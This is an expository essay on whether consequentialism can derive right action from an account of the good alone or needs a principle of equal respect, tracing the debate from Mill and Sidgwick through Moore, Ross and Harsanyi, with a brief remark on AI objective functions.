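# Can consequentialism derive right action from the good alone, or does it need a principle of equal respect? The debate and its bearing on AI objectives

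## The good, the right and the rule that connects them

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of acts depends only on the value of their consequences. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in Britain from the late eighteenth century to the early twentieth. For a utilitarian, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, whoever enjoys it. According to Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Elizabeth Anscombe introduced the term "consequentialism" in 1958 for almost any position on which no act is absolutely forbidden. Philosophers now mostly use it for theories descended from utilitarianism, many of which allow goods other than happiness.

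According to consequentialism, the right act is whichever brings about the most good. Some philosophers think an account of the good is enough to settle which acts are right. Others think a further moral principle is needed, usually equal respect, the principle that each person matters equally and that decisions must treat each person accordingly. The dispute is about the step from the value of outcomes to the permissibility of acts.

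### Why the good and the right need a link

A theory of the good is an account of what makes outcomes better or worse, and a theory of the right is an account of which acts are permissible, required or forbidden. In *Is the Right prior to the Good?*, Fink reports the common view that goodness belongs to outcomes and rightness to acts, but adds that acts can have a value of their own, since a killing might be bad in itself whatever its consequences. Even so, goodness comes in degrees, while an act is either permissible or not. Ranking outcomes from best to worst therefore doesn't show how good an outcome must be for the act that produces it to be permissible.

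A consequentialist theory needs a linking rule, which determines which acts are right given the values of the available outcomes. Jamieson and Elliot (2009), in *Progressive Consequentialism*, call this rule a "deontic principle" and treat it as a separate element of any consequentialist theory, alongside an account of what makes consequences good and a decision about what the principle applies to, such as single acts or general rules. Maximising permits only acts with the best available outcome, while satisficing permits any act whose outcome is good enough. Jamieson and Elliot favour another rule, on which an act is right if it makes the world better than it would have been had the agent not existed.

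Some consequentialists do without a linking rule. Chappell, in *Fittingness*, describes their assumption that there is a real question about what is valuable but no further question of right and wrong. Alastair Norcross and Roger Crisp, the "scalar" consequentialists whom McElwee (2020) discusses in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, rank acts from best to worst and reject any added account of obligation. McElwee thinks this gives up too much. The slogan that one ought to do what has the best consequences can mean that people have most reason to do it, or that they are morally obliged to do it and act wrongly otherwise. McElwee finds the claim about reasons attractive but the claim about obligation very hard to believe, because it makes blame and guilt appropriate for someone who gives away a great deal of money but could have given more. If that is right, obligation is a separate topic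 that a ranking of acts does not address. Scalar consequentialists also still need to explain how the lives of different people combine into one ranking, which is where much of the difficulty lies.

Fink goes further and argues that every plausible ethical theory must at some point infer what is right from what is good. Suppose someone believes that lying and killing are always wrong, but has no option except to lie or to kill. If "ought" implies "can", one of the two must be right, and Fink argues that finding out which requires comparing how good they are. This last step seems too quick, because the person might rank the two duties by strictness without asking which outcome is better, though a consequentialist could not.

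### Sen's division of utilitarianism

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen took utilitarianism apart in 1979, in an article called "Utilitarianism and Welfarism". Qizilbash (2021), in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, sets out Sen's definitions, which come to this:

- *Act consequentialism*: an act is right if and only if the state of affairs it leads to is at least as good as each of those the alternative acts would have led to.
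- *Welfarism*: the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities of the individuals in it, and increases with them. "Utility" here stands for a person's conception of their own well-being.
- *Sum-ranking*: one collection of utilities is at least as good as another if and only if its total is at least as large.

Of welfarism, sum-ranking and act consequentialism, only the last concerns the right. The other two concern the good: welfarism is a claim about what counts, and sum-ranking is a claim about how it combines across people. Sen's act consequentialism also combines two separable ideas, that only outcomes matter and that only the best outcome is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* separates them. It lists eleven claims within classic utilitarianism, with maximising and equal consideration of persons as separate entries. Most pairs of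 these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can often reject one and keep the rest.

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, use the division to show how much information each step discards. Welfarism reduces everything about *n* people to *n* numbers. Sum-ranking then adds those numbers into one total, which leaves no record of who has what. They object that persons then count for no more than individual petrol tanks do in a study of national petroleum consumption. But a consequentialist can accept welfarism and reject sum-ranking. Sen and Williams point to a principle, common in economics, on which actions are judged by their consequences and consequences by the welfare of the worst-off person alone.

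### Three people and three options

Suppose an official has to choose between three policies, P, Q and R, which affect only three people. The numbers give each person's well-being.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The example takes for granted that the results are certain and that one scale measures all three lives. Both are large assumptions, and philosophers still argue about how to compare one person's well-being with another's. Grant them, and the choice still depends on the standard:

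- The largest total picks P.
- Maximin, the standard that ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person fares, picks Q.
- Strict equality picks R.
- The rule that a total of at least 15 is enough permits both P and Q.

The well-being facts are the same throughout. Four officials could agree on every number in the table and still reach different decisions, and measuring well-being better would not resolve their disagreement.

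In moving from Q to P, two people gain 3 units each and the third loses 3. Someone who counts every unit alike sees a net gain of 3, while someone who gives the worst-off person's loss more than double weight sees a net loss. Both can claim to be treating people as equals. Bentham's slogan was that each person should count for one and none for more than one. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, grants that this is a sort of egalitarianism, but adds that valuing everyone's well-being equally is not the same as valuing equality in well-being. Someone who values everyone's well-being equally, but not equality itself, would choose P. R is worse than Q for everyone.

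The official who accepts any total of 15 and the one who insists on the largest total rank the outcomes the same way: P, then Q, then R. They disagree only about the rule that links the good to the right. We can't tell from the choice of Q alone whether the official who makes it thinks Q is the better outcome, and so disagrees with these two about the good, or accepts that P is better overall but thinks it wrong to impose it on the third person.

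Some of the outcomes may also have no ranking relative to each other. An official might refuse to trade one person's well-being against another's, and call an outcome better only if it is better for everyone. Q is then better than R. But P is better than Q for two people and worse for the third, so neither is better, and the same goes for P and R. On Sen's definition of act consequentialism, no option is now right, because none is at least as good as all the others. Qizilbash calls this a "moral gap" and closes it by revising the definition so that an act is right if its outcome is not worse than any alternative. The revised definition permits P and Q and forbids R, as the threshold of 15 does for an unrelated reason.

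Economists express such rankings as a social welfare function, W(u₁, u₂, … uₙ), in which each *u* is one person's utility. *Lessons from economics* explains that they call the function "utilitarian" when W is the plain sum. In artificial intelligence, an objective function is the mathematical quantity that developers train or program a system to maximize. Whoever writes one faces the same problem as the official, because they have to decide both what the quantity measures and whether maximizing it is the right way to act on it.

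### Which rules count as consequentialist

In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*, Vallentyne (2006) gives two conditions that all the usual definitions of consequentialism share, and these limit which rules can link the good to the right. Supervenience requires that the value of the consequences fully determine which acts are permissible. Two acts with equally valuable consequences must therefore have the same status, and if two situations offer options that match value for value, the permissible acts must match too. Value Promotion requires that if an act is permissible, any more valuable alternative is also permissible. Without this second condition, a theory that permitted only the worst available act would count as consequentialist.

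Let the value of an outcome be its total, so that P, Q and R are worth 21, 18 and 12. Maximising permits only P. It meets both conditions because it depends only on the three values and no act is more valuable than P. Satisficing with a threshold of 15 permits P and Q. It also meets both conditions, since the only act more valuable than Q is P, which is already permissible. The result is the same if "good enough" means 80 per cent of the best available total, one of the versions Vallentyne mentions, because the threshold is then 16.8 and P and Q both exceed it.

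An official who permits only R violates Value Promotion, because R has a total of 12 and the official forbids P and Q, which are both more valuable. If the official's reason is equality, this violates Supervenience too, as a second choice shows. Its options are (7, 7, 7), (10, 6, 2) and (8, 3, 1). The totals are again 21, 18 and 12, so by the measure of value used here this is the same choice as before. But the official now permits the act worth 21 and forbids the act worth 12, so what the official permits depends on something other than the value of outcomes.

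An equaliser can respond in two ways. One is to put equality into the value of outcomes. Vallentyne's conditions allow this, since they leave open whether value is a total, an average, a ranking that starts from the worst-off or a degree of equality. R then becomes the best of the three outcomes, and an official who permits only R is an ordinary maximiser. However, ranking by equality alone is incompatible with welfarism on Sen's wording, although Eggleston (2019) presents the two as compatible in *Consequentialism and Respect*. Sen's wording requires goodness to increase with well-being, but this ranking places R above Q even though everyone is worse off in R. The other response is to leave this family of theories and say that Q is the better outcome but that choosing it would still be wrong.

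The two responses have different implications when nobody is choosing. Suppose the weather will bring about either Q or R. Someone who thinks equality makes R the better outcome should hope for R, but someone who thinks equality is a duty on those who distribute things is free to hope for Q, where all three people are better off. The responses therefore differ in substance, even though some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be represented as a form of consequentialism. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* concludes that, if they are right, the label would mean little.

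The conditions also exclude some theories whose defenders call them consequentialist. Jamieson and Elliot add an efficiency requirement to their rule of improvement. An act must do as much good as possible with the effort the person is willing to make. Suppose an easy act would add 5 units of value, and two harder acts that take equal effort would add 10 and 12. Their rule permits the act that adds 5 but forbids the one that adds 10. This violates Value Promotion, at least if effort does not itself count in the value of outcomes.

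### Pure and impure consequentialism

Vallentyne's conditions describe the structure of a theory but don't specify where that structure comes from, which is what the two sides dispute. This report uses its own labels for the two sides. *Pure consequentialism* is the claim that the right follows from the good without any further moral principle. *Impure consequentialism* is the claim that the right follows from the good only together with a further moral principle, such as equal respect.

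Neither label determines what anyone should choose. A person can choose P because a larger total is a better outcome and the purpose of acting is to bring about better outcomes, or because respecting people equally means giving each unit of their well-being the same weight. Eggleston describes both arguments for utilitarianism, and they lead to the same criterion of right action. Pure consequentialists are also not maximisers by definition. They could be satisficers, provided that the permission to stop at "enough" came from their account of the good and not from a view about how much people can fairly be required to do.

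Pettit offers an argument that partly supports deriving the right from the good alone. Suppose the good is respect between persons, and that it is neutral, meaning it gives every agent the same aim. Pettit argues that telling agents to show respect in their own dealings, even where that means less respect in the world overall, in effect gives each of them a private aim, which is to show respect themselves, and so abandons the neutral good. If he is right, anyone who starts from a neutral good has to promote it.

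Pettit's idea of neutrality gives the official little help in choosing between P, Q and R. The total, the level of the worst-off person and the degree of equality are all neutral in his sense, and promoting them leads to P, Q and R respectively. A pure consequentialist has to show that one of them is what makes outcomes better, without relying on any claim about what the third person is owed. The philosopher James Griffin came to think that the better one understands the human good, the harder it is to believe that the right always derives from it. Appealing to equal respect raises a different difficulty, because people have used it to defend both equal weights and equal shares, and the claim that each person matters equally does not settle which is right.

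## Mill, Sidgwick and Moore: maximising as self-evident or true by definition (1851–1930)

### Spencer's charge and Mill's reply

In 1851 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer accused utilitarians of relying on a moral principle that they had not acknowledged. His theory, in *Social Statics*, started from every person's right to as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else. Utilitarians scorned such rights, but Spencer answered that their greatest happiness principle presupposes that all people have an equal right to happiness. He wrote that they were standing on "an adversary's mine", in a passage reprinted by the online forum Liberty Matters (2014). If he was correct, utility can't be the foundation of morality, because it depends on a prior principle about what people are entitled to.

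Spencer had hardly read the people he was attacking. Liberty Matters' *Did Herbert Spencer Misrepresent Benthamite Utilitarianism?* (2014) reports that he recalled late in life having known of Bentham only as the promoter of the greatest happiness principle. But his objection doesn't need much scholarship, because Bentham's dictum that each person counts for one does sound like a principle about persons. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill offered the dictum as a commentary on the principle of utility, which he thought would have no rational meaning unless one person's happiness counted for exactly as much as the same amount of another's.

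In a note to the book's last chapter, Mill replied to Spencer that utilitarians suppose only that "equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable", whoever feels them. This is not a premise behind the principle of utility but "the very principle itself", he argued, because "happiness" and "desirable" are synonyms. If utilitarians presuppose anything further, he added, it is only that "the truths of arithmetic are applicable to the valuation of happiness".

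This reply is partly right. A right to happiness would be a claim that one person has against others, and under Mill's principle nobody has such a claim. When the official chooses between P (10, 9 and 2) and Q (7, 6 and 5), Mill's principle counts each of the two gains from choosing P as being as good as the third person's loss is bad. P is therefore the better outcome, and the third person has no entitlement that would rule P out. The principle gives equal weight to units of happiness. On this reading, Bentham's dictum means only that everyone's happiness goes into the total at the same rate, and the third person counts for one even in P.

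The appeal to arithmetic is weaker. The official can use arithmetic to show that 10, 9 and 2 make 21, but not that 21 measures anything important. We know from facts about heat, not from arithmetic, that two rooms at 20 degrees do not make 40 degrees of warmth. That the happiness of separate people adds up to something that makes an outcome better is likewise a further claim, and an official who gives extra weight to the worst-off person can do the sum correctly and still deny it. Calling "happiness" and "desirable" synonyms doesn't help either. If they were, the principle that happiness is desirable would mean only that happiness is happiness, and it would have needed no defence against Spencer.

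So Mill replaced a principle about rights with a disputable principle about value. He was also inconsistent, because in the main text beside the note he wrote of everyone's "equal claim" to happiness, which is much closer to what Spencer had accused him of believing. The philosopher Will Kymlicka later treated the two versions as different readings of utilitarianism. Neither version determines which acts are right. Mill's best-known formula, that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness, ranks acts but doesn't imply that only the best one is permissible.

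Mill and Spencer disagreed only narrowly. Spencer protested in a private letter that he did not oppose utilitarianism and regarded happiness as the ultimate end of morality. He thought people could fully attain it only by working out, from the laws of life, which kinds of action necessarily produce it. Mill reported this in an addition to the note and objected only to the word "necessarily".

### Sidgwick's derivation

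The Cambridge moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick distinguished claims about value from claims about duty. In an early chapter of *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he observed that calling conduct right implies that reason dictates it, whereas a moral ideal can also appear "attractive rather than imperative". A person might therefore see that an outcome is good and still ask whether they must bring it about.

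His derivation starts inside a single life. Sidgwick treats a person's "good on the whole" as a mathematical whole, whose parts are the goods of different moments, and holds that a later moment matters neither less nor more than the present merely because it is later. He then builds the notion of universal good in the same way, out of the goods of all human or sentient beings. Reflecting on how the parts relate to this whole, he finds two propositions self-evident and deduces a third from them:

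- *Equal importance*: from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", no individual's good is more important than any other's, unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other.
- *Aiming at the general good*: a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, so far as their efforts can attain it, and not merely at a part of it.
- *Benevolence*, which follows from these: each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, except where it is smaller, or less certain to be known or attained.

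Equal importance is purely a claim about value. A spectator who could change nothing could accept it. The duty comes from the requirement to aim at the general good. Someone who rejected that requirement could agree that a stranger's happiness matters as much as their own and still see no obligation to help the stranger.

Whether this makes Sidgwick a pure consequentialist depends on what kind of principle that requirement is. He presents it as something a rational being can see, and it has nothing to do with respecting persons, so a pure consequentialist might call it a principle of reason and not an extra principle of morality. But it is still a claim about what people are bound to do. It would follow from the account of the good alone only if "good" were defined as "what one ought to aim at", and Sidgwick knew that this definition risked tautology. He remarks that it brings the maxim "one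 ought to aim at one's own good" close to one. Adding "on the whole" makes the maxim informative, because it then requires aiming at the whole of one's good and not at the part nearest in time, and the same applies to the good of everyone.

Utilitarians still need two more things. One is a reason to rank outcomes by the sum of people's goods. Equal importance rules out favouritism, but it does not favour the total over maximin, which is also impartial. If the first and third persons in P exchange lives, the worst-off person still has 2. Sidgwick introduces the sum earlier, when he assumes that the goods of different people make up a whole as the moments of one life do. He gives no separate argument for this assumption. John Harsanyi and R. M. Hare later tried to derive the sum.

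The other is the requirement to maximise, since a person can aim at the general good and stop when they have done enough. Sidgwick comes closer to ruling this out when he says that he ought not to prefer his own lesser good to the greater good of another, which he finds as evident as a mathematical axiom. But this covers only conflicts between the agent and someone else, and the official choosing between P and Q has no stake in the result. Sidgwick also appeals to the "plain man", who he thinks would say without hesitation that it is wrong to pursue one's own happiness when this sacrifices another person's greater happiness and nobody else gains. It isn't obvious that plain people would say this about every small difference in happiness. Sidgwick admits that common sense asks for somewhat less benevolence than his maxim does, and explains the gap by suggesting that people do the most good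 when they concentrate on those close to them.

Sidgwick admits that his argument can't refute every egoist, meaning a person who recognises only their own happiness as an ultimate end. If the egoist claims that their happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed them to seek it, Sidgwick argues that they can be shown that it is no more important a part of universal good than anyone else's equal happiness. But an egoist who says only "I ought to seek my own happiness" makes no such claim, and in his concluding chapter Sidgwick allows that this person "may avoid the proof". He considers the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and he can't see how to prove that it should not decide a person's ultimate end. A utilitarian can then only show the egoist that serving others is in their own interest.

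Sidgwick held that even someone who finds benevolence self-evident may think it irrational to sacrifice their own happiness, and that morality is not fully rational until somebody shows that benevolence and self-interest never conflict. He also conceded that his argument would convince someone who already believes in independent duties of truth and justice only that benevolence is one moral axiom. Showing that benevolence is the sole or supreme axiom takes further argument.

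### Moore's definition of duty

G. E. Moore, Sidgwick's former student, called the concession to egoism absurd. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he complained that Sidgwick had never defined phrases such as "the ultimate rational end for himself". Moore thought that whatever is good is good absolutely, so an egoist has no separate "good for me" to pursue. On this view, egoists cannot refuse to take the universal point of view by appealing to their own good. Moore still had to explain why anyone must promote what is good, and he did so by defining duty.

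In the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, Moore claims that "I am morally bound to perform this action" means the same as "this action will produce the greatest amount of good in the universe". He calls this "demonstrably certain" and argues by elimination. When people call an act their absolute duty, they imply that it is unique in value. They can't mean that it is the only valuable thing in the world, since there are many duties and they can't each be the only valuable thing. For the same reason, they can't mean that it has more value in itself than anything else. They must therefore mean that the whole world will be better if they do this act than if they do any alternative. An act is a duty if it will cause more good than every alternative, and it is right, or permissible, if no alternative would cause more.

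On Moore's account, a linking rule needs no defence. Someone who agrees that P is the best outcome but says that the official may choose Q has misunderstood the word "may". But Moore assumes what he needs to show. He starts from the claim that a duty is unique *in value*, which anyone who thinks that people should sometimes do less than the most good will reject. They will say that a duty is unique in being required. Moore relies on the same assumption when he says that "it would have been better not to do it" is obviously equivalent to "it ought not to have been done".

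Within a year, Bertrand Russell objected in *The Meaning of Good* (1904), a review of Moore's book, that the supposed definition is "not a definition, but a significant proposition, and in fact a false one". He imagines someone urging a friend to do an act because it would have the best results. If the friend asks why that is a reason to do it, the answer has to be "Because you ought to do what will have the best results", which plainly adds something to what the friend has already accepted. If Moore's definition were correct, this answer would add nothing, because it would mean that the act with the best results is the act with the best results.

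Moore should have seen this coming, since he had used the same kind of reasoning to prove that "good" can't be defined as "pleasant" or as anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Influence on Moore* separates two arguments in his book. Applied to "ought", they run as follows:

1. *The barren tautology argument.* If "ought to be done" meant "will produce the most good", the principle "one ought to do what will produce the most good" would be a tautology. A tautology gives nobody a reason to act. Utilitarians offer the principle as a reason to act, so the two phrases can't mean the same.
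2. *The open question argument.* A competent speaker can know that an act will produce the most good and still intelligibly ask whether they ought to do it. If the phrases were synonymous, understanding the words would be enough to answer the question.

The encyclopedia traces the barren tautology argument back through Sidgwick to the seventeenth century, but credits Moore with inventing the open question argument. It suggests that Moore needed this second argument to defeat the definition of "good" as what we desire to desire, which Russell had once proposed. Russell then used Moore's reasoning against him.

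Both arguments can be challenged. As the encyclopedia notes, the barren tautology argument has no force against a philosopher who wants only to explain what a word means and doesn't offer the definition as a reason for doing anything. Moore could hardly give this reply, because he used his definition against moralists who thought that the end never justifies the means, and they understood the word he was defining. The open question argument assumes that synonyms are obvious to everyone who understands them. It also can't rule out an identity that people have to discover. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but name the same substance, and a utilitarian might say that rightness similarly turns out to be the production of the most good. Defenders of that theory would have to argue for it against rival theories, because it wouldn't follow from the meaning of "right".

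Russell also pointed out that Moore departed from his own definition. Moore thought that murder must sometimes have better results than obeying the rule against it, but that people ought always to obey because nobody can identify those cases. This makes duty depend on what a person has reason to expect, whereas his definition makes it depend on what will actually happen. Russell concluded that "ought" is indefinable and that ethics needs at least one self-evident proposition about what people ought to do. He suggested "do what, so far as we can judge, will have the best consequences", but doubted whether even that is quite true.

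Crisp's *The Right and the Morally Good* reprints, with a commentary, the opening chapter of the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross argues there that "good" cannot simply mean "pleasant", because people have fiercely disputed whether the good is just the pleasant, and nobody fights over a statement that is true by definition. He thinks the same reasoning counts against Moore's definition of "right": even if the right act always produces the most good, that is not what people mean by calling it right. Bentham faces the same difficulty. He said that "right" has no meaning apart from utility, and also that the greatest happiness is the right end of action. Sidgwick had noticed that these claims together amount to saying that aiming at the general happiness is conducive to the general happiness, which is a poor foundation for a moral system. Crisp agrees that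 the open question argument refutes such definitions, but doubts that studying the meanings of words is the best way to find out what people have most reason to do.

By then Moore had changed his mind. In *Principia Ethica* he had held that being a duty and being expedient are the same predicate. In *Ethics* (1912) he looked for the characteristic that *makes* right acts right, and he stated that "duty" and "expediency" differ in meaning, since otherwise it would be "a mere tautology" that our duty is always to do what will have the best possible consequences. Ross thought the later book somewhat equivocal, but took Moore's settled view to be that it is self-evident that the right act and the act with the best results always coincide. This is much closer to Sidgwick's position.

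### Ross's promise

Ross then argued that Moore's principle is not self-evident. Skelton, in *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, retells Ross's central example with farmers. Ted has promised to help Ed with the harvest, which would produce 1,000 units of good. He then finds that he could instead help Belinda, to whom he has promised nothing, and produce 1,001. If all other consequences are equal, Moore's principle requires Ted to break his promise for one extra unit. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thinks that hardly anyone would find this self-evident. He grants that a much larger gain could justify breaking the promise.

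A utilitarian can reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's confidence in one another and breaking it weakens that confidence. Suppose keeping the promise adds 30 units and breaking it removes 20. Helping Ed then totals 1,030 and helping Belinda 981, so the utilitarian agrees with common sense that Ted should keep his promise. Ross answers that the numbers can always be adjusted. If the harvest with Belinda is worth 1,051, breaking the promise again produces more good, by 1,031 to 1,030, and the utilitarian must tell Ted to break it for a gain of one unit. Ross also describes a case in which confidence plays no part, where two men are dying alone together and one has made the other a promise. Ross does not believe that the duty to keep it disappears because nobody will ever know.

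A consequentialist could also count the breaking of a promise as bad in itself. This lowers Belinda's total again, but Ross can adjust the example to restore a surplus of one unit. His question is whether the smallest surplus, of whatever kind, is enough to release someone from a promise. His example with equal gains raises a more basic problem. If keeping the promise and breaking it would do the same amount of good, he would not hesitate to keep it. No theory on which the value of the consequences fully determines what is permissible can support this judgement, because it has to treat the two acts alike.

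Ross's explanation is that utilitarians recognise only one morally important relation between people, the ability to benefit each other. People are also promisers, debtors, friends and parents, and each relation grounds what he calls a *prima facie* duty, a consideration that settles what to do unless a weightier one opposes it. In another of his cases, Ted could do Ed himself 1,001 units of good by some act other than the promised one, and Ross still thinks the promise counts against that act. Ed is the beneficiary either way, so the case raises no question of fair shares. It is therefore an objection to both pure and impure consequentialism, and does not show that consequentialists need a principle of equal respect.

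Ross also retains maximising, as a *prima facie* duty to bring about as much good as possible. He finds this duty self-evident, and says that a person under no special obligation ought to do whatever will produce the most good. An official who owed nothing in particular to any of the three people would be in that position. Ross disagrees with Moore about whether this is the only duty, and Sidgwick had already said that his own argument could not prove that it is.

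The promise case is not a proof either, as Ross accepts. He can only ask doubtful readers to reflect again. Sidgwick had reflected, and reported that "I ought to keep my promises" was not self-evident to him, while the duty to prefer another's greater good was. Ross tried to give up his belief that promises bind independently of their results, and couldn't. Sidgwick held that we should be less confident of a seemingly self-evident proposition when someone else denies it, and this applies to both men. Ross saw no other way to establish that the right act is always the one with the best results. He knew of no attempt to deduce it, and checking it case by case would mean tracing the effects of acts into an unending future. The principle may still be true, and someone who thinks it through as Sidgwick did may find it self-evident. But a person can deny it without misusing the word "ought", because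 the disagreement is about what people ought to do.

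## Harsanyi and Hare: deriving the sum of utilities from rationality and impartiality (1953–1991)

Sidgwick had assumed that the goods of different people add up, and the economist John Harsanyi set out to prove it. After a short note in 1953, Harsanyi (1955) argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that anyone who handles risk rationally and defers to unanimous preferences must rank outcomes by a sum of people's utilities. R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher at Oxford, tried to derive the same sum from the meaning of moral words.

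### Preferences between lotteries

Harsanyi took his account of rationality from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 published a set of conditions on preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any option that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
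- *Transitivity*: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B still prefers it when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- *Continuity*: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer some gamble between A and C to B, and prefer B to some other gamble between A and C.

Suppose someone prefers a week at the sea to a week in the city, and a week in the city to a week at home. We assign the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between the city and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the sea and a 20 per cent chance of home, the city has a utility of 0.8. In any lottery over these outcomes, we can replace the city with that gamble, which leaves only some overall chance of the sea, with home as the alternative. The person prefers the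 lottery with the larger chance of the sea. That chance equals the lottery's *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

We can therefore describe a coherent person as maximising expected utility, whether or not they ever calculate anything. The four conditions don't determine what the person wants, since a miser, a saint and someone who enjoys cruelty can all meet them. Harsanyi likewise described rational behaviour, in a 1977 article reprinted by Sen and Williams, as the consistent pursuit of well-defined goals, which may be selfish or unselfish. The utility numbers also have no natural zero or unit. Doubling all of them and adding 30 gives another correct scale for the same person, much as Fahrenheit is as good a scale as Celsius.

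### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi applied the conditions twice, to the preferences of each person and to the ranking that an official uses on behalf of society. He added one link between the two: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the official. Economists call this Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state what follows. The official's utility function W must have the form

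W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where each *u* is one person's utility, each *a* is a fixed weight and *b* is a constant. If the official also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the official can use weights that are all positive.

The reason is easiest to see with two people. Let each person's worst outcome have utility 0, and let W be 0 when both people get their worst outcome. Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

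| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Person 1 gets *x*, person 2 gets *y* | Both get 0 |
| Second lottery | Person 1 gets *x*, person 2 gets 0 | Person 1 gets 0, person 2 gets *y* |

In both lotteries, person 1 has an even chance of *x* or 0 and person 2 has an even chance of *y* or 0, so each is indifferent between the lotteries. The official must then be indifferent too, so W(x, y) + W(0, 0) equals W(x, 0) + W(0, y). Since W(0, 0) is 0, the value of the joint outcome is the sum of the values of person 1's part and person 2's part.

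Each part must also be proportional to the person's own utility. Person 1 is indifferent between 5 for certain and a coin toss between 10 and 0. If person 2 has 0 throughout, the official must be indifferent too, so W(5, 0) is half of W(10, 0). The same reasoning works for any numbers, so W is a weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this kind of proof assumes that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992, and other proofs don't need it.

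The Pareto condition excludes some serious moral views, though Harsanyi called it weak and "hardly objectionable". Suppose two people can have 4 units of utility each, or can let a coin decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Both prefer the coin, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. An official who judges every final result by its worst-off person will give them 4 each, against both their wishes, because the coin is certain to leave one of them with 0. The official may be wrong, but isn't simply overlooking what the two people want. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the condition when it covers risky prospects.

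### Where equality enters

Nothing so far makes the weights equal. An official who gives each aristocrat ten times the weight of each commoner can meet every condition of the theorem. We also can't say yet what equal weights would be, because doubling u₁ while halving a₁ leaves W unchanged.

Whether unequal weights amount to favouritism depends on how a unit on one person's utility scale compares with a unit on another's. Suppose that the numbers in P (10, 9 and 2) and Q (7, 6 and 5) are utilities, each on the person's own scale, and that the official gives the third person a weight of 3. P then scores 25 and Q scores 28, so the official chooses Q, apparently favouring the third person. But we could equally well measure the third person's utility in units a third of the size. Their 2 and 5 would become 6 and 15, and the official would be adding everyone's utility at the same rate.

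Harsanyi thought that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when a family has one nut left at the end of a trip and must decide who needs it most. We imagine having the other person's tastes, education and circumstances, and assume that their reactions otherwise resemble our own. He conceded that no observation can confirm this assumption, but argued that we also rely on it whenever we believe that other people are conscious.

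Even if utilities are comparable, the official still needs a reason to weight them equally. Harsanyi provided one by adding an axiom, symmetry, which he explained as the requirement that "different individuals should be treated equally". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a similar principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The aggregation theorem yields a sum with unspecified weights, so their equality comes from a separate principle of impartiality, not from rationality.

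Whether that principle makes Harsanyi an impure consequentialist depends on how we understand it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk word it as a claim about the value of outcomes, which a pure consequentialist can include in an account of the good. Harsanyi uses the same formula but words the principle as a claim about how to treat people, which is closer to equal respect.

The theorem also gives no linking rule, so an official could accept the ranking and still think that the second-best option is permissible. Harsanyi got maximising from treating ethics as a branch of the theory of rational behaviour, and he applied it to rules rather than single acts. For him, an act is right if it conforms to the rule that would produce the most social utility if everyone followed it.

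### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other argument, which he published first, starts from an account of moral judgement. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made them rich is expressing a personal preference. Harsanyi proposed that the preference would become a moral judgement if the millionaire chose between capitalism and socialism as though equally likely to end up in any position in society, with the tastes of the person who holds it.

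With *n* positions, each has a probability of 1/n. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which here is the average of everyone's utilities. If the three people's utilities are comparable, the observer values P at 7, Q at 6 and R at 4, and chooses P. For a fixed number of people, the option with the highest average also has the highest total.

Equality enters the argument through the observer's equal chance of being each person. An observer with a 90 per cent chance of being an aristocrat would be just as coherent but would reach a different result. Harsanyi chose equal chances because he thought they represented the moral point of view, so here too he assumed impartiality from the start.

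The American philosopher John Rawls used a similar device from 1957 onwards and arrived at a different rule. His choosers also don't know their own place in society, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list three changes: the choosers imagine being representatives of social classes instead of individuals, they may not use probabilities, and they follow maximin. Of the three policies, maximin selects Q. Harsanyi considered maximin a "highly irrational decision rule". Someone following it would prefer R, where everyone has 4, to an outcome in which two people have 100 and the third has 3.9. Rawls defended this caution by citing special features of the choosers' situation.

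Ignorance of one's own position therefore isn't enough to justify the sum, because the result also depends on how the observer deals with risk. Risk also isn't obviously the right model for conflicts between people. The observer who picks P accepts a one-third chance of having only 2, but the actual third person has 2 for certain and may not be consoled that the gamble would have been prudent for somebody else.

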